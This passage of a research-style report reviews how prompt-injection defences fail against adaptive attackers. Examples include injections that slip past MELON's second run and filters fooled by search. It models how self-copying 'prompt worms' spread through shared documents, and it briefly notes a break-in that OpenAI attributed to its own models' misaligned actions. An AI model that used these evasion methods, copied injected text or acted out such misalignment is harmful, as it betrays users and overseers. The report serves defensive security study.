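| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

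These defenses did much better in fixed tests. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The MELON defence was easier to bypass when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the document rather than the user. The automated attacker got past MELON in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked. Once it had the paper and the code, it wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

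The researchers used several kinds of attacker. One was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning and had 32 separate sessions of five attempts on each case. Another kept a pool of candidate injections and had a language model rewrite the best ones. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose better words, but they found this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.

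The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges, which were based on AgentDojo. They wrote their injections in a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and could try again. The researchers could compare the participants with the automated search on a subset of the challenges. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

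These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending email would lack. The automated search had access to each filter's score for how likely a passage was to be hostile, so it could measure whether a revision was closer to getting through. The researchers also assumed that attackers had a great deal of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a group of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

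That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but the vendors who favour layers claim only that layers make attacks harder, and the paper does not measure how much harder. It mostly tests defences one at a time, although the researchers report that combinations of filters failed too. They still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### Hidden costs of training and filters

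Jia and colleagues had tested five defences a few months earlier, using a single graphics card. They scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task. The developers of two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, had reported scores of 0.04 and 0 for attacks that search for effective wording. When Jia and colleagues used more varied tasks, the same type of attack scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on one benchmark. After they adapted the attack to each defence, it scored 1.00 and 0.46.

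Those results come from only 50 cases, and the attack needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Gemini. Against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, a known, hand-written attack scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on the other without internal access or adaptation. OpenAI has improved that training since, so these two figures describe the early version.

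The defended models were also less useful for ordinary language tasks, on which the undefended model scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The defenses' developers had missed this loss because they compared their models with a much older one, which both the defended and undefended versions could beat.

In one test, Meta's filter PromptGuard caught every attack but also flagged 89% of the harmless texts. Yet it scored 0.92 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a filter ranks hostile texts above harmless ones. A good ranking is little help if the cut-off, the score above which a product blocks a text, is in the wrong place. Another filter, Attention Tracker, had a perfect ranking score on one benchmark and still missed 69% of the attacks.

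When Jia and colleagues adapted the simple hand-written attack to SecAlign, it did slightly worse than before, perhaps because the new version was about twice as long. So when another study reports that a defence withstood an adaptive attack, the reason may be that the attack was weak.

### Defences outside the model

Defences such as CaMeL put the rules in ordinary program code, so an attacker can't get past them just by manipulating a filter or a model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that the evidence for most of these designs still comes from fixed benchmarks, as it did for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The paper describes how a proper adaptive test should work and applies it to one design, Progent.

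Progent uses ordinary code to check each tool call against a list of what the agent may do, but a language model writes the list and can extend it as the task proceeds. The researchers therefore attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already approved.

Without Progent, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases. With Progent, it succeeded in 4.2%, and the adapted attack in 2.6%. The researchers suspect the adapted attack did worse because making the request sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent withstood the adapted attack, but the test was small. It used one modest model, Qwen2.5-7B, eight user tasks in each of three settings, and a single hand-written attack. In one setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the results there were uninformative. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which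 is building security tools on the same principle, and they say their result does not establish that such designs are safe.

Ma and colleagues tested more designs with a better attacker, a language model that proposed injections and had six rounds to improve them. The only feedback it received was whether the injections had succeeded, and it was not told which defence the agent used. Each injection also had to work across different user requests, since someone who plants text in a hotel review or an email rarely knows what the reader's assistant will be doing.

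Adapting helped attackers most against filters. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, attack success rose from 0% to 28.0% of cases against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against PIGuard with a different agent, more feedback and a larger search, so the success rate depends on the test setup as well as the filter.

The designs that restrict actions did better. CaMeL was the most effective overall. Progent let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o mini. ROPE, which checks where the details of a sensitive action came from, also kept the attack success rate low. The success rate against DRIFT more than doubled, from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and attackers can deceive that model in the same way as a filter.

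The case for withstanding attackers who adapt is strongest for CaMeL and ROPE, because rewording an injection does not change where its text came from. But both still depend on someone writing the right policy. A rule that lets the assistant send supplier files to any address in an email would allow the theft even if the software enforced the rule perfectly.

The protection also made the models less useful for ordinary tasks, and CaMeL had the largest effect on four of the five main models. DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed without any attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers had helped create ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, so they had an interest in the comparison, although two of those three performed poorly.

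The attacks' success also depended heavily on how much the user's request specified. Some tasks specified everything, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others left the details to a document, such as paying a bill in a file. The most open tasks let outside text determine the action itself, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the most open ones. In an open task, the injection can look like ordinary data because the user has asked the agent to act on whatever it finds.

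Asking an assistant to "deal with the morning's email" is close to the open end of that scale. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. For open requests, Progent and DRIFT often did so by limiting the agent to reading. Either would protect the manager from the stranger's email, but she might have to answer her other messages herself. ROPE instead requires the details of a sensitive action to come from the user.

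### Figures from developers and contests

Developers now publish their own results against adaptive attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested several models at Google DeepMind, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their attacker was 16 agents that wrote injections, shared notes and looked at one another's best attempts. The group had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios.

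The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model may refuse to steal a password for safety reasons even after an injection has misled it about whose instructions to follow. The results therefore measure how well a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, and may overstate how often it would do something plainly harmful. They could be a better guide to prompt worms, since copying a paragraph into a reply also looks harmless.

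The table lists the Argon result alongside other recent figures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, are Anthropic's, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's system card.

| Target | Task for the attacker | Attempts allowed | Safeguards outside the model | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cause one harmless, unrelated tool call | 150, then 320 per scenario | Off | Google DeepMind | 13% of scenarios, then 34% |
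| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Hijack an agent in AgentDojo | 25 per scenario | On | Google DeepMind | 6 of 80 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hijack a programming agent | 1, 10 and 100 | Unclear | Anthropic published it, using Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks collected in Gray Swan's contests | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan | 8.5%, estimated |
| Agents with published defences | Hijack an agent in AgentDojo | Repeated tries by more than 500 people | On | Nasr and colleagues | All 40 challenges |

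These rows can't show which company's model is safest, because the tasks, attackers, numbers of attempts and ages of the models all differ. Even the two Gemini rows aren't comparable, since the test with safeguards on used a different attacker, different tasks and far fewer attempts.

In the Argon test, attacks succeeded more often when a stronger model ran them. Google's smaller Gemini Flash models did not succeed against Argon in any scenario within 150 tries, while Argon succeeded against another copy of itself in 13 scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate was 24% when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked and 66% when Argon did. A vendor's published figure can therefore become out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the product hasn't changed.

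Public contests show the same difference between old and new attacks. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect injection, people found attacks that worked against leading models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is progress against those particular attacks, but they conclude that the problem is far from solved and that vendors should not rely on training alone.

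Companies that run openly available models face a greater risk. Attacks succeeded against each of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 99 of the 100 scenarios. These models score well on general ability tests, so a buyer could easily assume that they resist injection too.

### A pipeline with few safeguards

Many companies send documents to a model through a short program and store the output, rather than using an assistant backed by a red team. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested such a pipeline on industrial paperwork, including safety data sheets, customs forms and supplier offers. In each run, they gave the model a prompt, a required output format and a document, and they counted an attack as successful if the output contained signs of the injected instruction.

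Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. Half of the trials placed the injection in the prompt itself, which would require access that a supplier normally lacks. When the injection was in the document, 57.0% of attacks succeeded. These were fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted them might have done better.

The average covers very different models. The rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Claude Sonnet that appears in the paper as both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded most often against three small, openly available models, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The study therefore provides evidence about pipelines with few safeguards, but little about the best-defended products.

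Its most useful finding is that an attack's success depended on the kind of instruction. Attempts to override the original task often failed, and they never worked against Claude. Attempts to replace a true fact with a false one, which can look like a colleague's correction, succeeded in 45% of trials against Claude and in every trial against GPT-4o.

### What a hundred attempts can do

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

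P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 1% chance of getting past the defence (p = 1%) and the attacker sends 100 (n = 100), the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who needs the price list only once therefore has about a 63% chance of getting it.

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the success rate is 1% because one assistant in a hundred always obeys a certain passage and the others never do. An attacker who sends the passage to the manager's assistant a hundred times would still have only a 1% chance of success. If the attacker sends it to a hundred companies that use the same product, it might work at none of them or at a great many, because their assistants share the same weaknesses.

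Learning from earlier attempts, by contrast, raises an attacker's overall chance of success. If the chance rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 3% on the hundredth, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 87%.

Both effects seem to appear in the published figures. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63.0%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

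Argon's figures suggest the opposite. From its 13% after 150 attempts, the formula predicts about 26% after 320, but the attackers reached 34%. This may be because they shared what they had learned, though with only 100 scenarios, some of the gap could be chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the formula correctly predicts 90% after 320 attempts. A company cannot know in advance which effect will be stronger, so a test with 15 attempts is poor evidence about what happens after 300.

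### When detection and bans limit the attempts

Vendors can reply that no real attacker would get 320 tries. Failed attacks leave traces, as David C points out, and a vendor that notices them can close the attacker's account. This could help a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the vendor detects one failed attempt in ten and bans the attacker at once. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

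0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

even if the attacker would otherwise have kept trying for ever. Detection doesn't have to be very good to be worth having, provided that a ban really ends the attempts.

That condition holds best when the attacker has to use an account with the vendor and cannot easily get another. This is true of someone who types injections into a company's chatbot while logged in as a customer, or who practises on a paid product that checks its customers' identities.

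The stranger who emails the purchasing manager has no account that her assistant's vendor could suspend. Her company can block the stranger's address, but a new one costs almost nothing. The stranger can also buy the same assistant, send test messages to a private mailbox and email the manager only when one works. The vendor's filters also scan that mailbox and may catch the tests, but the vendor has to pick them out from all its other customers' mail.

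An attacker can avoid the vendor, and any risk of being banned, by practising on an openly available model. But the injection then has to work on a different model. The low success of old contest attacks against recent Gemini and Claude models suggests that injections often fail to transfer.

Limits on attempts therefore help most when the product is already hard to attack. Reducing the number of attempts from 320 to 150 lowered attackers' success rate against Argon from 34% to 13%. Six rounds of revision were enough to get past the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, so a vendor would have had to cut off the attackers almost immediately.

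The reply is even weaker against a prompt worm, because the worm's later attempts come from paying customers' legitimate accounts. Closing those accounts would stop the customers' work along with the worm's copies.

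## Whether injected prompts would spread in real use

Banning an attacker does not remove copies of a prompt worm already in other people's mailboxes and folders. Whether those copies multiply depends on how often other models read each one and how often reading it produces another copy.

### The reproduction number

The formula for the document assistant's shared folder works for any carrier, including a message or an agent's memory, with k as the average number of times that another model reads it and c as the chance that the model both follows the instruction and copies it:

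R = k × c

Suppose the purchasing manager's document assistant draws on each saved report five times. If it follows and copies the instruction in 30% of those readings, R = 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. One infected report then leads to 1.5 more on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58. If the chance is 15%, R = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and each round is smaller than the last. The average total, including the first report, is

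1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

A filter that stops only half the copying would therefore turn a growing outbreak into one that ends after about four reports. Blocking just over one copy in three would be enough to stop a worm with an R of 1.5. The filter that stops half would still be poor protection against theft, because an attacker who needs to get the price list only once can keep sending emails until one works.

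This assumes that the filter misses copies at random. If it recognises half of all possible wordings but never the one the attack uses, R stays at 1.5. A low R also limits only the number of copies that come from each starting document, so an attacker who plants 1,000 infected documents would still end up with about 4,000. While there are few carriers, an outbreak can also die out by chance. If each infected document is read five times, and each reading independently has a 30% chance of producing a new copy, an outbreak that starts from one document dies out about 32% of the time, even though R is above 1.

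How often an injected prompt is read depends partly on how long its carrier stays in use. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how fast an infected session passes its state to others and how fast infected sessions recover or get isolated. For a single type of agent, dividing the first rate by the second gives the reproduction number, R. If an infected assistant creates one new carrier every two days, R is 0.5 when the security team isolates the assistant after one day and 3.5 when the team takes a week. According to the paper, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold for growth, so a company has to estimate R from its own systems rather than from a benchmark that tests a single step.

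*EVOMAL* (2026) uses a similar model for coding agents that save reusable pieces of work, called skills, in a library. It links two defences to the factors they change in the model. A counter-prompt makes agents less likely to copy the harmful text, and a signature check limits which new skills enter the library. The model assumes that an agent's copy is as infectious as the attacker's original, which is doubtful because language models often paraphrase.

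The safeguards for email and document assistants divide in the same way.

| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the assistant's earlier reports out of its search | k | Staff may need those reports |
| Finding and removing infected files quickly | k | Somebody must recognise them, including renamed copies |
| Training or warning the model | c | New wording may work |
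| Screening what the assistant saves to memory | c | A worm can also spread without using memory |
| Returning only dates, numbers or yes-or-no answers | c, almost to zero | Users often want a written reply |
| Asking a person to approve each message | c | The person may not read it, or the text may be invisible |

Because the factors multiply, two modest improvements can be enough to bring R below 1. Cutting the readings from five to four and the chance of copying from 30% to 20% lowers R from 1.5 to 0.8.

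### Experiments with groups of agents

The first experiments used agents built to talk to one another. In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), a malicious prompt passed from agent to agent inside simple multi-agent systems. Self-replicating prompts did better than ordinary injections in most of the scenarios, which included data theft and disruption. A tagging defence combined with other techniques for marking text greatly reduced infections. Lee and Tiwari also pointed out that the attack text was often visible to a person reviewing the messages.

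Another early experiment, Agent Smith, simulated up to one million agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that the researchers put one hostile image in one agent's memory, and the jailbreak spread exponentially to almost all the agents as they chatted in pairs. Here k is high by design, because the agents constantly read each other's messages. The experiment therefore shows what happens when contact is plentiful, but it doesn't measure how much contact real assistants have.

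*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent that can control a computer and join group chats. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. On a private network, the researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action, and the attack succeeded in 63% of them. The most successful route, an infected add-on that agents recommended to each other, worked 82% of the time. In separate tests, the worm passed through up to five agents in a row, and it weakened mainly because models changed the wording as they passed it on.

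If the 63% rate applied to every meeting between two agents, an infected agent would need to meet only two others for R to exceed 1 (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). But the infected agent in these trials could keep persuading a target that hesitated, which a paragraph in a report can't do. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but when Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations, they found no deployment that enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

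*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) reports more reassuring results from teams of six coding agents. While each team worked through a list of programming tasks, one agent had instructions to spread a belief to the others by private message. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Harmless beliefs, such as concern for whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model were susceptible to the idea that AI should dominate humans, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to it.

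When the infected agent could reach the others only through one intermediary, the belief usually didn't spread past that intermediary. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues, all four of whom have ties to Anthropic, call the risk "real but currently limited".

The finding about harmful content is less reassuring for prompt worms, because a request to repeat a paragraph looks harmless. A worm could spread widely through that request alone, and halve the figures in a report only where the model also follows that instruction. The warning is easy enough to add that it is worth including in any team of agents, although an attacker who knew about the warning could reword the worm to get around it.

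### Spread through shared documents

Most office assistants can't message each other directly. They are connected only because their users exchange files, as the purchasing manager does with her colleagues and suppliers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested whether an injection can spread through those exchanges. It simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 people, each of whom had an OpenClaw assistant with its own private memory. The assistants read, wrote and edited documents only when their users asked. At the start, only one document contained an injection.

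To spread, the injection had to get into the first assistant's memory, reappear in a later document about something else, and then enter the memory of the next assistant that read that document. A chain of two means the injection spread once after the original infection. The table gives each model's average over two runs of every simulation.

| Model | Assistants that took on the attacker's goal | Runs with a chain of at least two | Runs with a chain of at least four | Chance that a clean assistant took on the goal after reading an infected document |
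|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Even the most resistant model usually accepted the goal once it had read an infected document. The worm slowed because infected assistants often left it out of the documents they wrote. Across the four models, 69% of those documents contained the attacker's claim, and for Luna and Kimi the share was about half that. For Luna, the chance that reading one infected document and then writing a new one would produce another carrier was roughly one in four (0.69 × 0.35 ≈ 0.24). A vendor that tests only whether its model obeys an injection would miss whether the model passes it on, and for Luna that second step limited the worm more than the first.

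The researchers also ran each model in three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected documents. The worm reached 60% to 80% of the Luna assistants and at least 77% of the others. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, so R started above 1. It fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The outbreak grew slowly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because a worm in an office can spread only as fast as people open each other's files.

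Assistants varied widely around these averages. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. A security team could therefore screen the most widely shared files first. If it could block every transmission from the most prolific fifth, an R of 2.1 would fall to about 0.65. In the large simulations, the three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so a company could often guess which assistants would spread an attack most.

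The worm's main advantage in these tests was a server run by the attacker, which collected documents from infected assistants and repaired damaged copies of the injection. A company can remove that help by letting its assistants contact only approved addresses. When the researchers tested a version without the server, the text degraded with every hop. It also helped the worm that all the assistants in a simulation used the same model and that the researchers had tuned the attack to it. The manager's suppliers may use other products. An ordinary classifier could also recognise every infected memory from the main attack, though it wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

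Developing the attack took much more work for strong models. The researchers needed 4,002 test runs to find an attack that spread among Luna assistants, and they stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. By then, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of the Grok chains. Luna's results had been similar at that stage, so the search may have failed on Grok only because of the limited budget. An AI agent did most of the searching, which suggests the cost will fall.

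According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI discovered self-copying injections in June while using its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. The injections worked through email, files and Slack messages against versions of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents. It has added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals, so future models will encounter these attacks in training. This is the only defence the large vendors have described that specifically targets copying. OpenAI expects it to make the models more robust, but a figure for how often they still copy an injection would be more useful to deployers.

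### What the AI-driven worms add

The experiments on worms that break into machines measure spread through software vulnerabilities rather than through injected prompts. The University of Toronto's worm copied itself to about 62% of its test network in seven days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities and gained elevated access to 23.1 machines, a number equal to 73.8% of the vulnerabilities found. It reached as many as seven generations. Guan and colleagues found that any single attack was fragile, and that the worm succeeded because its many copies kept trying.

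*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable web applications and install a working copy of an openly available model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Anthropic's October 2026 experiments on household devices did not produce a full replicator because, according to Tom's Hardware, models small enough to run on the devices could not reliably finish the replication sequence.

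None of these results gives a value for k or c, because a prompt worm needs neither a flaw in each new machine nor hardware to run its own model. So neither the Toronto result nor Anthropic's failure to build a full replicator shows whether an injected passage would spread through an office.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported "Summarize with AI" links that planted lasting instructions in assistants, telling them to recommend particular businesses. This is the clearest evidence that people outside research plant such instructions. The text did not copy itself, because it didn't tell assistants to put the recommendation in the next document they wrote. But the campaign shows that ordinary businesses will try to manipulate assistants when they can make money from it. A business that also wanted its recommendation to appear in its customers' reports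 would have a motive to add the copying instruction that a prompt worm needs.

A second case concerns llms.txt, a file that websites use to give information to AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers a study that found references on 120 domains to resources that nobody had claimed. A criminal could claim one of them and put malware there, and an agent that treated the file as instructions might install it. According to TechRadar's headline, agents did install suspicious code inside corporate networks. Here too the text did not copy itself, since the install command stayed on the company's website and each agent had to read it there. Most of these cases may not have started with a hostile author, because outdated or invented documentation was enough.

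Deliberate injections in these files seem to be rare. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them and found injections in only a few. But one popular file can have many readers. In the formula, k for a software company's installation page could be in the thousands while c is zero, so one bad page can do a lot of damage without starting an epidemic.

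Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a more natural place for a prompt worm because agents there both read and write posts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. The count is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any agent obeyed or repeated a post. In another experiment that the paper describes, on coding agents' skill files, an infection meant to spread through social posts never reached a second hop.

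*The Promptware Kill Chain* collects mixed cases, in which injected text has also helped ordinary malware spread. In a supply-chain attack of this kind, the malware can multiply through infected software packages, while the attacker uses the injection only to gain initial access. Such an attack counts as damage from prompt injection, but it is a prompt worm only if the agents also reproduced the injected text.

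The evaluation group METR (2026) found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the break-in to its own models' misaligned actions, so it was not an injection attack.

### Whether to expect an outbreak

The main reason to expect an outbreak is that k, the number of assistants that read each infected document, will grow as more people use assistants, even if no model becomes easier to deceive. Suppose six people receive each of the purchasing manager's reports, and an assistant that reads one copies an injection 30% of the time. If one recipient in five uses an assistant, R, the average number of new infections each infection causes, is 6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the worm dies out. If three in five do, R is 1.08, and the worm spreads. Memory makes this worse, because an assistant that read an infected file in March may still be adding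 the text to new files in May. If a company resets the assistant's memory but leaves the infected files in place, the assistant will probably be infected again.

Attackers also need only one success, because anyone who obtains a finished attack can reuse it. The document experiment took thousands of runs on Luna, but many companies run cheaper models, on which the same work was easier and the worm reached nearly everyone. Controls that would stop the worm exist, but Zhang and colleagues found nobody using them.

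Those who doubt that there will be an outbreak can point to several reasons. A worm has to survive repeated summarising by models that were never asked to preserve it, and in these experiments its text decayed without the attacker's server. The newer models often resisted harmful content, and vendors can train them against copying, as OpenAI has begun to do. Real offices use a mixture of products and have staff who read a strange paragraph and delete it. A vendor that recognises the text can block it for all its customers at once. Criminals may also not want a worm. Someone after one company's price list gains little from infecting its suppliers, and every additional copy makes discovery more likely. The attackers who most want to spread their text widely, such as the advertisers in Microsoft's findings, have so far managed without making it self-copying.

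On present evidence, an outbreak inside one organisation is much more plausible than one across the internet. Colleagues often use the same assistant, share folders and build new reports from old ones, which raises both factors. A supplier may use a different assistant, or none. An internal outbreak would still leave the purchasing manager with dozens of doubtful reports, and a few could reach other companies by email and start new outbreaks there.

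A company could measure R directly. With the vendor's help, it could place a harmless test passage in 200 documents used by a closed group of staff, block outgoing mail, and count the copies a month later. Suppose it finds 120 copies made from the original documents and 30 more made from those copies. That is 120 / 200 = 0.6 new copies per document in the first generation and 30 / 120 = 0.25 per copy in the second. The second figure is the better guide because it measures how well the text spreads once the assistants are working from their own versions of it. If the 120 copies instead led to 160 more, R would be about 1.3 and the company should expect a real worm to grow. A better-written passage might spread more, so the test should use the strongest one the company's red team can find.

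A telling sign of spread in real use would be the same unusual passage appearing in documents that assistants wrote at several organisations, including some the attacker never contacted. A chain of three or four such organisations would show that prompt worms can spread in real use, and if the number of affected organisations rose from week to week, that would show that R was above 1. Google and Microsoft are in the best position to look, because they store mail and documents for many companies. If they searched regularly and reported finding no such chains, that would be good evidence against an imminent outbreak. The lack of reports so far is much weaker evidence, because few deployers keep the records they would need to notice a chain.
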